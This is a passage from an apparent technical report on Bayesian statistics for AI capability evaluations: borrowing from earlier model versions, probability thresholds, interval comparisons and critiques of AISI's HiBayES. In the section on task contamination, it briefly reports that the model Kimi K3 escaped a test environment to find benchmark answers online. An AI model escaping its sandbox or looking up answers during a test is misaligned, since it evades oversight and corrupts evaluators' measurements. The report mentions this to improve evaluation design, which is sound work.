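With a success rate of 33% and ω = 0.5, a₀ is about 0.15, so 100 old attempts count as about 15 new ones. 1,000 old attempts would count as only about 18, and no amount of old data could count as much more than that. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) reports a related result for a broad class of models: the best exponent depends on the size of the historical sample as well as on how far the old and new data diverge. A developer that chose a₀ = 0.1 for 100 old attempts should not keep it for 5,000, because the old data would then count as 500 new attempts.

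### Mixture priors

A fixed a₀ is a form of static discounting, in which the old data get the same weight however the new version performs. Dynamic discounting reduces the borrowing when the new results look different from the old ones. It is meant to protect against prior-data conflict, which occurs when the prior made the observed data very improbable. The conflict in the example is severe. If the analyst uses the old results at full weight as the prior, the probability of 16 or more successes in 20 attempts is about 1 in 9,000.

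A mixture prior is the simplest dynamic method. It combines a prior based on the old data with a vague one:

p(θ) = w × p_old(θ) + (1 − w) × p_vague(θ)

The weight w is the analyst's prior probability that the old data are a good guide. As in EXNEX, the new data update it, here to

w′ = w·m_old / (w·m_old + (1 − w)·m_vague),

where m_old and m_vague are the probabilities that the two priors had given to the observed result. In the example, the old data gave exactly 16 successes a probability of about 0.00009. A uniform prior makes all 21 possible counts equally likely, so it gave 16 successes a probability of 1/21, or 0.048. Starting from equal weights, the old data keep only about 0.2% of the weight, and the probability that the new version exceeds the threshold is 99.5%.

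New data can change the weight given to old data even when the prior weight is fixed in advance, which some statisticians have doubted. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2023) show this in *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* with a variation on the secukinumab trial. They gave 75% of the weight to a prior based on old data, with a mean response rate of 26%, and the other 25% to a vague prior, then supposed that four of only six placebo patients responded. The weight on the old data fell to 47.5%, and the estimated response rate was 47%, compared with 31% without the vague prior. They also prove that an analyst who is unsure of the weight gains nothing by giving it a prior, because only the mean of that prior affects the result. A plan therefore needs to state only one number for the weight.

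The table shows the probability that the new version exceeds 50% under each method, for the result in the example and for two less striking results.

| New version's successes | Old data ignored | Old data at a tenth | Old data in full | Half-and-half mixture | Weight left on old data in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 20 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.01% | 2.1% | 78% |
| 12 of 20 | 81% | 54% | 0.3% | 63% | 22% |
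| 16 of 20 | 99.6% | 94% | 2% | 99.5% | 0.2% |

The mixture works well at the extremes but less well in the middle row. The observed success rate there nearly doubled, from 33% to 60%, but 20 attempts are too few to rule out the old rate, so the old data still lower the probability from 81% to 63%. If the developer had agreed to act at 75%, borrowing would have changed the decision.

The result in the middle row also depends heavily on the choice of vague prior. A normal prior on the logit scale with a standard deviation of 10 puts most of its probability on success rates very close to 0 or 1, so 12 successes in 20 are unlikely under it. If an analyst used it instead of the uniform prior, thinking that it assumes even less, the old data would keep 62% of the weight instead of 22%, and the probability of exceeding the threshold would drop to 31%. The plan therefore has to specify the vague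 component as exactly as the informative one.

Another dynamic method, the normalized power prior, gives a₀ its own prior and estimates it along with the success rate. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that this method can discard the old data completely but can never fully pool them with the new data, even when the two data sets agree and are both very large. For a capability evaluation, borrowing too little is probably safer than borrowing too much.

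Dynamic discounting reduces the damage from a mismatch but does not eliminate it. *A Bayesian Hybrid Design with Borrowing from Historical Study* (2024) simulated trials that added historical patients to the control group. The false positive rate was about 10% when the historical and current controls both had a 30% response rate. At the highest level of borrowing, these trials detected an effective drug 92.5% of the time with a fixed power prior and 88.1% with a dynamic one. When the current controls' true response rate was 35%, the false positive rate rose to 23.8% with the fixed prior and 17.5% with the dynamic one. Five percentage points is a small change between AI model versions.

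### Trends and random walks

Power and mixture priors both take the old version's success rate as the best guess for the new one. A trend model instead uses the order of the versions:

α_v = α_(v−1) + βt_v + ε_v, with ε_v ~ Normal(0, ω²)

Here t_v is the number of months since the previous version, β is the average gain per month, and ε_v is the part of the change that the trend does not explain. If β is zero, the model is a random walk, in which each version starts from its predecessor and may move in either direction. In the worked example, a random walk with ω = 0.5 gives a probability of about 89% that the new version exceeds the threshold, and a positive β would raise that probability.

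Clinical statisticians use a similar model in platform trials, which test a changing list of treatments over several years against a shared control group. Patients' outcomes may improve over that time for reasons unrelated to the treatments. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the Bayesian Time Machine, which smooths the control group's response rate over time. It borrows from all periods when there is little drift and mainly from adjacent periods when there is more. In simulations, its estimates had a smaller mean squared error than estimates that used only concurrent controls or pooled all controls. The breast cancer trial I-SPY 2 used the method across 23 experimental therapies.

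*Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) describes the Time Machine as using a second-order model, which in its usual form sets each change equal to the previous one plus random error, so that α_v − α_(v−1) = α_(v−1) − α_(v−2) + ε_v. The Time Machine also assumes that time affects every arm of the trial equally. The equivalent assumption for AI models is that a new version improves by the same amount on every kind of task.

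A developer with four earlier versions has observed only three changes between versions, so its data provide little information about β and even less about ω. The prior on ω then largely determines how much the model borrows, as the prior on σ does when there are few groups. Results from other developers' models could help if their releases follow a similar pattern.

### Two large jumps

The success rates in the worked example resemble a real case. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for K3. That is a gain of 2.1 on the logit scale, or more than four standard deviations under a random walk with ω = 0.5.

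Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 that Moonshot trained further, using much more computing power for post-training than it had before. On the company's internal test of long coding tasks, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%, a gain of 0.2 on the logit scale. The gain in exploitation was about ten times as large, which an evaluator would have had little reason to expect from the version number. An evaluator who had set ω from the coding results would have borrowed far too much for the hacking test, and a statistical model that assumed equal gains on all tasks would have been badly wrong.

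Data from a closely related build can also mislead in the other direction. Moonshot removed security-related material from the training data before the open release, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the exploit tasks. Maier (2026) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that these scores counted tasks solved within three attempts. An analyst could not combine them with single-attempt success rates, even for the same model.

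The other jump came with Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well AI models exploit software flaws, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A statistical model with a gain of β per month would have centred its prior about 7β too low. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, by about three months.

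A model's name is also not enough to identify its version. Some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview with cyber abilities close to those of GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. An analysis of the April version that matched earlier results by name alone could have borrowed from the weaker checkpoint.

These two cases attracted attention because they were jumps, so they are weak evidence of how often jumps occur. A developer could estimate that frequency for each capability from its own past releases. Until then, a plan can allow for jumps by giving ε_v a Student's t distribution instead of a normal one. It could also use a commensurate prior, which centres the new version on the old one and estimates how closely the two agree. Chen and colleagues use a form with two regimes, where the standard deviation of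 the change is about 0.07 in one and mostly above 0.6 in the other. On the logit scale, this means assuming that a new version is either nearly the same as the old one or may be very different.

### When the evaluation changes too

Two model versions with identical abilities could still score differently if the evaluator changed the test, for example by changing the scaffold. OpenAI has rebuilt its set-up for capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden string. Epoch AI keeps the results from before and after the change as separate series, one for o3 and older models and one for GPT-5 and newer models. Combining them would confuse improvements in the set-up with improvements in the models.

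The reasoning budget, or the number of tokens a model may use on an attempt, raises the same difficulty. For AISI's simulated networks, Epoch AI used only runs with a budget of 100 million tokens. It made an exception for the older model GPT-4o, which had a limit of 10 million, because its performance had levelled off long before that limit. A plan could sensibly adopt the same rule and count old results from a smaller budget only if more tokens would not have helped.

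Task contamination is harder to deal with. If the tasks or their solutions have entered the new version's training data, its score may rise without any gain in ability. The same can happen when a model looks up the answers during the test. Constantin mentions that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August after escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. In these cases the new data are unreliable, but a mixture prior would lead the analysis to drop the old results because they conflict with the inflated score. Discounting old data is meant to handle changes in the model, so contamination has to be addressed with new tasks.

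The FDA says that the relevance of old data depends partly on their age and on differences in measurement, and it suggests reanalysing old data with the new methods where possible. Drug companies cannot repeat an old trial on the same patients, but evaluators can often regrade stored transcripts with the new grader and rerun the old version in the new scaffold with the new budget. If the old version still succeeds about a third of the time, its earlier results remain relevant. If it now succeeds four times out of five, the change in set-up explains the new version's score. Rerunning the old version takes extra attempts, which reduces the number that borrowing saves.

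### What borrowing saves

Borrowing can save many attempts when versions really do differ little. In the first row of the table, the new version succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts, and with the mixture prior, the probability of exceeding the threshold was about 2%. Without the old data, it was 9.5%, and reducing it to 2% would have taken nearly 50 attempts at the same success rate. The old results therefore replaced more than 25 new attempts. If each attempt costs hundreds of dollars, that saves several thousand dollars on a single task.

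In medicine, the investigators in the secukinumab trial could draw on historical placebo data, so they assigned 24 patients to the drug and only 6 to placebo. This reduced the trial's cost and length and made recruitment easier. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, argues that borrowing may become more necessary as new therapies target narrower groups of patients. Evaluators who can run only a few attempts at very long tasks have a similar shortage of data.

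Borrowing is easiest to justify when the developer has a reason, independent of the scores, to expect little change. Such a reason is easier to give for a version that differs only in speed than for one that was trained much further. A shared base model is not enough, since K3.1 Pro had the same base as K3. The plan should state the reason along with the discount.

Evaluators can also borrow information about the tasks rather than the old version's success rate. In the model logit(p_jv) = α_v + δ_d + η_j, they can give the new version's ability α_v a vague prior and use earlier versions' results only to estimate how hard each task is and σ, the spread between tasks. Knowing which tasks are hard helps if the new version attempts only some of them. This approach allows the new version to be stronger than the old one, but it assumes that the tasks keep roughly the same order of difficulty from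 one version to the next. That assumption may fail on tasks that need a skill the new version has learned. Borrowing only σ is safer because the order can change as long as the tasks remain about as varied in difficulty as before.

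## Deciding from the probability that a threshold is exceeded

A developer still has to turn the posterior into a decision. The usual rule takes one line:

act if Pr(θ > a | data) > c

Here θ is the measure of capability, a is its cut-off, and c is the probability above which the developer acts. The FDA describes rules of this form for drug trials, where θ is the size of the treatment effect. Regulators want c to be high in those trials because a company whose drug meets the rule may get to sell it. In a test of dangerous capability, a model that meets the rule brings its developer extra obligations, so a cautious developer wants c to be low.

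### Which quantity has to exceed the threshold

The plan has to define θ. θ could be the mean success rate over the tasks, the rate on a new task of the same kind, or the rate on the task the AI model does best, which is the worst case if the capability is dangerous.

These choices can lead to different decisions. Take the beta-binomial model from earlier, and suppose a large evaluation has shown that the average success rate is 25% and that φ = 2, so the tasks differ widely. If the threshold is 50%, the mean is almost certainly below it. A new task drawn from the same distribution has an 18% chance of a success rate above 50%, and a set of 30 such tasks has a 99.8% chance of including at least one. A developer with c = 10% would do nothing if the plan were based on the mean, but would act if it were based on a new task or on the task with the highest success rate in the set.

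Which quantity to compare with the threshold depends on the threat. Mean performance across tasks suits a threshold about replacing a whole research staff, which requires competence at many tasks. If one working attack is enough to do serious damage, the model's performance on its best task matters more. If attackers will choose targets that no evaluator has tried, the plan should specify performance on a new task. Neither benchmark accuracy nor generalized accuracy, the two quantities NIST distinguishes, would measure performance on a single new task, because both are averages.

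A plan for identifying the task with the highest success rate should use pooled estimates, because the highest raw score is partly luck. If all 30 tasks had a true success rate of 25%, the AI model would still have a 45% chance of succeeding in six or more of ten attempts on at least one task.

### Scores close to the threshold

AISI illustrates the case for using probabilities with a threshold of 25% correct answers. Few people would dispute that a model scoring 75% has crossed it. But a rule based on the score alone treats 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky, although the difference is probably noise. More data do not solve this problem if the true value lies at the threshold. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, discuss the same problem in manufacturing. When a production process is exactly as good as the standard requires, a rule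 that compares the estimate with the standard approves it about half the time, even with a large sample.

A cut-off on the probability can also make the decision depend on a difference too small to be meaningful, such as a single success. With a uniform prior, 1,000 attempts and c = 10%, a developer would not act after 232 successes, which give a probability of 9.7%, but would act after 233, which give 11%.

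Under this rule, the lowest score that triggers action depends on the amount of data. With the same prior and the same c, the developer would act after 1 success in 10 attempts (10%), 20 in 100 (20%) or 233 in 1,000 (23.3%), and this cutoff approaches 25% as the uncertainty shrinks. If AISI's two scores came from 1,000 attempts, they would give probabilities of 48% and 54%, and the developer would act on both. With c = 50%, the developer would act only on the higher score, but the rule would then be nearly the same as one based on the score alone.

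When there are only two actions, a small change in the probability near the cutoff can change the decision. A plan can make this matter less by specifying an intermediate action in advance, such as running another 100 attempts if the probability that the threshold is exceeded falls between 1% and 10%.

### Calibration, direct reading and expected loss

The FDA describes three ways to choose c. In the first, the trial's designers choose c to keep the chance of a false positive low. For drugs, the usual limit is a 2.5% chance of declaring success when the drug has no effect, which corresponds to c of about 97.5% with a uniform prior.

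That convention would be a poor one for dangerous capabilities. Suppose an AI model makes 20 attempts at a task and the threshold is a 50% success rate. With c = 97.5%, the developer would act only after 15 or more successes. A model with a true success rate of 70% would get fewer than 15 successes 58% of the time. If developers want to calibrate c to an error rate, they should probably limit how often the rule misses a model at or above the threshold.

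The second way is to read the probability directly from the posterior. If Pr(θ > a | data) is 3%, there is a 3% chance that the AI model is over the threshold, and the developer decides whether that is tolerable. This is easy to explain, but the 3% is credible only if the prior accurately describes what people knew beforehand, rather than being chosen for convenience.

The third way is to minimize expected loss. Let P stand for Pr(θ > a | data). A miss means failing to act on a model that is over the threshold, and a false alarm means acting on one that is not. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a miss cost L units. If the developer acts, the expected loss is (1 − P) × 1. If the developer does not act, it is P × L. Acting is better when

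P × L > 1 − P, or P > 1/(1 + L).

So c = 1/(1 + L). If the two errors are equally bad, c is 50%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, c is 1/101, or about 1%. Jiang and Yang derive the same cut-off for approving a factory's process, which is acceptable if the probability that it is below standard is at most 1/(1 + L).

The table shows what different cut-offs would mean for 20 attempts, a uniform prior and a threshold of 50%.

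| Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms | c | Successes needed to act | Chance of acting if the true rate is 30% | If it is 50% | If it is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/39 | 97.5% | 15 | under 0.1% | 2% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 11 | 2% | 41% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 7 | 39% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 5 | 76% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The first row shows that any choice of c implies a judgment about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, even if the developer never states one. A developer who used the drug-trial convention would be acting as if a false alarm were 39 times as bad as a miss. The last row shows that a cautious choice of c can often trigger safeguards unnecessarily when there is little data. A model with a true success rate of only 30% would trigger them in three out of four evaluations. With 200 attempts and the same c, it would do so less than once in a thousand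 evaluations.

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of 45 problems, which gave a probability of about one in three that its rate on similar problems exceeded one half. A developer minimizing expected loss would act on this result if a miss were more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were 100 times as bad (L = 100), the developer would treat the model as below the threshold only if it solved 14 or fewer problems. A developer who has already set a low threshold (a) for safety, as Anthropic did, and then also sets the probability at which it acts (c) to 1% is allowing for the same risk twice.

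The derivation also assumes that all misses are equally bad, whether the true rate is 51% or 95%. A plan could instead use a loss that grows with θ. A computer can average that loss over the posterior just as easily, but outsiders would find it harder to discuss than a single ratio.

### From a cost ratio to a sample size

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same reasoning to work out how large a safety test has to be. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated rate of harmful outputs and an acceptable rate half as high. The developer may deploy the model if the posterior odds of the elevated rate are at most 1/L, or equivalently if its posterior probability is at most 1/(1 + L).

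Posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of the test result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one. The result therefore has to have a likelihood ratio of at most

1 / (L × prior odds).

With L = 100 and even prior odds, the limit is 0.01. If testers find no harmful outputs, they need 915 prompts to reach it when the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks can support such a claim for common harms but not for rare ones.

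These results depend heavily on the prior. If the developer had started from a 10% probability of the elevated rate instead of 50%, the limit would be 0.09, and 478 prompts would be enough in the first case. They also depend on the assumption that prompts are independent. Kaur notes that a benchmark with 25 variations on each template carries about as much information as one with 29% as many independent prompts if outcomes within a template have a correlation of just 0.1.

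The figure of 915 also does not reflect how likely a clean result is. A model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% would get through 915 prompts without a harmful output only about 1% of the time, so a developer who insisted on a clean result would hold back nearly every such model. A workable plan would need to use more prompts and allow some harmful outputs.

A cut-off near 1% also depends on the far tail of the posterior, where modest changes in the assumptions matter most. In the earlier example of 4 successes in 20 attempts, replacing the uniform prior with a Beta(5, 5) prior, which has the same mean, raises the probability of a rate above 50% from 0.4% to 1.2%. With L = 100, the developer would act only under the second prior. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found a related weakness in classifiers that either act on their own or refer a case to a person. At a cost ratio of 100 to 1,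 the cut-off was meant to guarantee 99% accuracy, but one classifier fell below 99% in 29% of the test splits. Those probabilities came from the classifier itself rather than from a statistical model's posterior, but a developer who plans to act at 1% has the same reason to check that probabilities near 1% are well calibrated.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Some proposals for AI evaluation compare intervals instead. AISI suggests concluding that two AI models perform differently if their 95% credible intervals do not overlap, and that they are equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A partial overlap is inconclusive. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), another Bayesian proposal, also declares a difference only when the intervals do not overlap.

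Two models' credible intervals can overlap even when one model is very probably better. If model A succeeds in 90 of 200 attempts and model B in 112 of 200, uniform priors give 95% credible intervals of 38% to 52% for A and 49% to 63% for B. These overlap, but there is a 98.6% probability that B's true success rate is higher.

Two 95% intervals can overlap even when a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, because the two estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the least favourable directions at once. If each estimate has a standard error of s, the intervals stop overlapping when the estimates are 3.92s apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the estimates are 2.77s apart. Waiting until the intervals separate therefore requires a 99.7% probability that the difference is above zero. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical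 Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists the belief that overlap means no significant difference among common misreadings of confidence intervals.

AISI's test for equivalence is riskier, because an interval can contain another just by being wide. Suppose an older model succeeded in 300 of 1,000 attempts and a new one succeeds in 5 of 10. The older model's interval, 27% to 33%, lies inside the new one's, 23% to 77%, so the two would count as equivalent. But there is about a 75% chance that the new model's success rate is more than ten percentage points higher. Running fewer attempts widens the interval, which makes it easier to declare equivalence. A developer could use such a result to argue that a new model needs no further safeguards.

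Calculating the posterior of the difference, d = θ_B − θ_A, solves this problem. The evaluator draws thousands of pairs of rates from the joint posterior and subtracts A's rate from B's in each pair. The share of differences above zero is the probability that B is better. To claim equivalence, the evaluator has to specify a margin in the plan, such as ten points, and require a high probability that d lies within it. In the last example, that probability is only about 24%.

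If both AI models attempted the same tasks, the analysis should pair their results, since a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), paired Bayesian intervals for the difference between models generally did better than unpaired ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods for pass-or-fail results from a single run and recommends the Bonett-Price interval, a non-Bayesian method for paired data. This interval contained the true difference at least 90% of the time in every setting, while a narrower interval did so only 80% of the time in the worst setting.

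Checking whether a single interval includes the threshold a is less misleading, but it implicitly sets the probability cutoff c. A developer who acts only when the whole 95% interval lies above a has set c to 97.5%, and one who acts unless the whole interval lies below a has set it to 2.5%.

### Simulating the rule before the run

For one task with a uniform prior, the error rates of a decision rule follow from the binomial distribution. For a hierarchical model, evaluators usually have to find the rule's operating characteristics, such as its error rates, by simulation, which requires two priors. The analysis prior is the one they will use on the real data. The design prior generates the true parameter values in the simulation, and it can represent the views of someone who disagrees with the analysis prior. The simulation has six steps.

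1. Fix the tasks, the number of attempts, the statistical model, the analysis prior, θ, a and c.
2. Draw an ability, a between-group standard deviation and a success rate for each task from the design prior. Calculate the true θ from them and record whether it exceeds a.
3. Simulate the attempts at each task.
4. Fit the model with the analysis prior, as if the true values were unknown, and apply the rule.
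5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times. Count how often the rule acts when θ is below a, how often it fails to act when θ is above a, and what share of the models it clears are really above a.
6. Repeat the whole exercise with other design priors. If the error rates are unacceptable, change the number of attempts or c and start again.

Evaluators find the error rate at a single value of θ by fixing θ at that value instead of drawing it. Ryan, Brock and colleagues (2020) estimated the false positive rate this way in *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses*, simulating 10,000 trials of a treatment with no effect. With that many simulations, an estimated error rate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

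If the design prior differs from the analysis prior, the share of cleared models that are above the threshold can be higher than the developer meant to tolerate. In the earlier example of 20 attempts at one task, with a threshold of 50%, a uniform analysis prior and L = 100, the developer clears a model with four or fewer successes. If the design prior is also uniform, only 0.09% of cleared models have a true success rate above the threshold. A reviewer might instead expect the rate to be close to the threshold and use a Beta(10, 10) design prior, which puts most of its probability between 30% and 70%. Under that prior, 1.9% of cleared models are above the threshold, about twice the 1% that the developer meant to tolerate.

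The FDA recommends trying a range of plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones. For a dangerous capability, a pessimistic design prior puts most of its weight at or just above the threshold. Outsiders can repeat the simulations with their own design priors only if they have the code. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which only two of 58 Bayesian platform trials had published their simulation code.

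### Repeated looks and the dispute over error rates

Statisticians disagree about whether a Bayesian rule has to control its false-positive rate. They disagree most when the analyst looks at the data repeatedly and may stop at any look, which is tempting in AI evaluation because results arrive one attempt at a time.

The posterior depends on the prior and the data, not on the analyst's reasons for stopping. Six failures in six attempts give the same posterior whether the evaluator planned six attempts or decided after each one whether to continue. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) makes a similar claim about the Bayes factor, which measures how much the data shift the odds between two hypotheses. It holds that experimenters who use the Bayes factor can stop whenever they like, and that they cannot mislead anyone by not disclosing that they did so.

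Arjas and Gasbarra (2023), in *Is control of type I error rate needed*, apply this view to clinical trials. They object to the common requirement that a Bayesian trial keep its false-positive rate below a fixed limit, because they think it inconsistently mixes two theories of statistics. They would instead control the false discovery probability, which is the probability that a positive conclusion is wrong, given that the trial has reached one. If a trial stops for success only when the posterior probability of an error is below 2%, the false discovery probability is also below 2%, no matter how often anyone checks the data.

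Critics of this rule ask how often it errs for a given true value. Massonnaud and colleagues simulated trials of up to 500 observations that declared success once the posterior probability of a benefit exceeded 95%. With a vague prior and a treatment that had no effect, the false-positive rate was 5% with one analysis, 17% with ten and 40% with an analysis after every observation. *Statistical significance and its critics* objects that if trials stop controlling this error rate, the rate will still be high, but the posterior will not measure it.

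The single-task example shows that both sides' calculations are correct. If the evaluator now checks after every attempt and clears the model as soon as the probability that it exceeds the threshold falls below 1/101, six straight failures would be enough.

| Quantity | One analysis after 20 attempts | A check after every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of clearing a model whose true rate is exactly 50% | 0.6% | 3.5% |
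| Share of cleared models above 50%, uniform design prior | 0.09% | 0.7% |
| Share of cleared models above 50%, Beta(10, 10) design prior | 1.9% | 7.5% |

The second row supports Arjas and Gasbarra. If the analysis prior is right, the share of wrong clearances stays below the promised 1% despite 20 looks. But that share is about eight times as high as with a single analysis, so a clearance is weaker evidence. Massonnaud and colleagues found the same pattern in one set of simulations, where the design and analysis priors were identical. The odds that a declared benefit was real fell from 332 to 1 with one analysis to 55 to 1 with ten.

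In the third row, the analysis prior is wrong and repeated looks do real harm. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) explains why by examining a well-known simulation that seemed to show optional stopping was harmless. In that simulation, the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder drew the true values from the same prior that he used in the analysis. He generated data from two hypotheses and stopped when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 for either, or after 25 observations. Results with odds of, say, 3.5 to 1 in favour of a hypothesis came from that hypothesis about 3.5 times as often as from the other. De Heide and Grünwald argue that only people whose prior represents their real beliefs can rely on this result, and that most priors in practice are defaults or conveniences. By their argument, a developer who chose a uniform prior because it looked neutral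 can't rely on it.

Stopping at the first opportunity also loses information. If an analyst checks constantly, the posterior probability when they stop is always close to the cut-off. In the example, every early clearance would have a probability between 0.6% and 1%, so a regulator who required 0.1% or less could not use any of them. If the model had no successes in the full 20 attempts, the probability would be low enough for almost anyone.

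For capability thresholds, reporting error rates at fixed true values seems better than not reporting them. The first row of the table does not depend on anyone's design prior, so a reviewer who distrusts the developer's prior can still use it. Massonnaud and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about trials with repeated looks, and warn against choosing c only to limit an error rate averaged over the investigator's own prior. In one of their designs, a single analysis could meet a 5% limit on that average with c as low as 70%, which a more sceptical reviewer would find far too lenient.

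Analysts can report these error rates without changing the posterior. Ryan and colleagues explain that the adjustment belongs in the design, where analysts can make the cut-off stricter to allow for the planned looks at the data. In simulations by Massonnaud and colleagues, ten looks required a cut-off of 98.8% instead of 95% and a maximum of 669 observations instead of 500. If the treatment worked, trials still stopped after an average of 393 observations.

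Ryan and colleagues found that false positives generally became rarer when a trial could stop early only for futility, meaning that success looked unlikely. Similarly, an AI developer worried about misses could let evaluators stop early only when the evidence is strong enough to add safeguards, and require every planned attempt before anyone concludes that the model is below the threshold. This rule can cause more false alarms, but it cannot lead evaluators to clear a model that the full run would have caught.

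## Analyses of benchmark data

Simulations show how a decision rule behaves when the data follow the assumed statistical model. Real benchmark results may not follow that model, so fitting it to them also tests its assumptions. AISI, NIST and several independent statisticians have fitted hierarchical models to such results. Their analyses give good reasons to model the groups in the data, but weaker reasons to use Bayesian priors to do it.

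### A prior that expected two domains to be alike

AISI demonstrated HiBayES with three examples. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model treated the logit success rates of the two domains as draws from a common normal distribution. It estimated success rates of 47% for coding (95% credible interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%).

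AISI recommends priors that data can easily overturn, but it gave the between-domain standard deviation a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1. Under that prior, the gap between two domains averages about 0.1 on the logit scale, and 95% of gaps are below 0.31, or about 8 percentage points for rates near 50%. The actual gap was 37 points, or 1.8 on the logit scale. Under the prior, the probability of a gap that large was about one in a million.

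This conflict has little effect on the results, because thousands of questions outweigh almost any prior. By a rough calculation, the data raised the standard deviation to about 0.35, and at that value the coding questions carry about 97% of the weight in the estimate for coding.

Ten questions per domain would not have been enough to outweigh AISI's priors. Suppose the AI model had answered 5 of 10 coding questions and 8 of 10 reasoning questions correctly. With AISI's priors, the estimates for both domains would have been about 63%, less than one percentage point apart. The probability that the coding success rate exceeds one half would have been almost 90%, compared with 50% from the coding questions alone under a uniform prior. With a prior scale of 1 instead of 0.1, the two estimates would have been roughly 13 points apart.

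AISI's example has 8,000 questions, so it can't show that the framework is reliable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, as AISI presents it. A prior predictive check would have shown the problem to anyone who thought coding and reasoning scores might differ by more than 8 points.

### The comparison with conventional methods

AISI's uncertainty estimates for these data practically agree with conventional ones when both are calculated at the 95% level. The conventional 95% intervals run from 44% to 50% for coding and from 83% to 85% for reasoning. AISI says that conventional estimates are much narrower than its own and could make evaluators overconfident, but its charts show 95% credible intervals next to conventional ranges of one standard error on either side of the mean, which are about half as wide as conventional 95% intervals.

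The conventional test in this example is also a poor choice. AISI uses a paired t-test, which needs equal numbers of questions in both domains, and then criticizes conventional statistics for that requirement. An ordinary comparison of two independent proportions doesn't need equal numbers, and it puts the difference about 25 standard errors from zero.

AISI's claim about the overall score is better supported. Counting all 8,025 answers equally gives 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. Averaging the two domain scores equally gives 65.5%, and HiBayES also weights the domains equally. An evaluator can calculate the equal average by hand, and its 95% margin of error for these two domains is about 1.5 points. Two domains are too few for any method to generalize to other domains.

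In the second example, AISI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on the four benchmarks that made up the two domains. Both the t-tests and the hierarchical model showed that GPT-4o was better on DS-1000, which contains data-science coding problems, and on BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about short texts. AISI adds that its intervals show a smaller gap on BoolQ. Conventional intervals for the differences also show this, at about 13 ± 4 points for DS-1000 and 5 ± 2 points for BoolQ.

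### Reasoning effort on GAIA

The third example most resembles a capability evaluation. Four AI models made up to ten attempts at each of GAIA's 165 tasks, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 11,650 attempts.

AISI compared three statistical models using WAIC, which estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data. A beta-binomial model that included reasoning effort did better than a binomial model that also included it and a binomial "null" model that left it out. AISI treats this result as evidence that reasoning effort matters. However, the best model differs from the null model in both its distribution and its inclusion of reasoning effort, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference helped.

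In the estimates, greater reasoning effort raised o3-mini's success rate at every difficulty level. It raised o1's success rate on easy and medium tasks, but not clearly on hard ones.

AISI also reports effects indistinguishable from zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. It tested each model at only one setting, so the data contain no information about the effect of changing it, and the intervals for these effects come from the prior. An analysis plan could require the final report to show the prior next to each posterior, which would make such cases obvious.

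The prior on φ, which controls how tightly the tasks' success rates cluster, also fitted the data poorly. Its mean was 10, a value at which 95% of tasks have success rates between 21% and 79% if the average rate is 50%. But on most tasks, AISI's AI models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. Most tasks have success rates close to 0 or 1 when φ is below 0.2, and the prior gave those values only a 2% probability. Data from 165 tasks could correct the prior, but data from a dozen tasks might not.

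### Stable estimates and accurate estimates

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined what happens with fewer data. It compared a simple confidence interval, a hierarchical Bayesian model and two bootstraps on question-answering benchmarks and an agentic benchmark. Bootstraps repeatedly draw new data sets from the observed one, with replacement, and measure how much the result varies. An item-level bootstrap draws individual items, while a cluster bootstrap draws whole groups.

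On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as the cluster bootstrap's. The paper concludes that the bootstrap's sensitivity limits its reliability.

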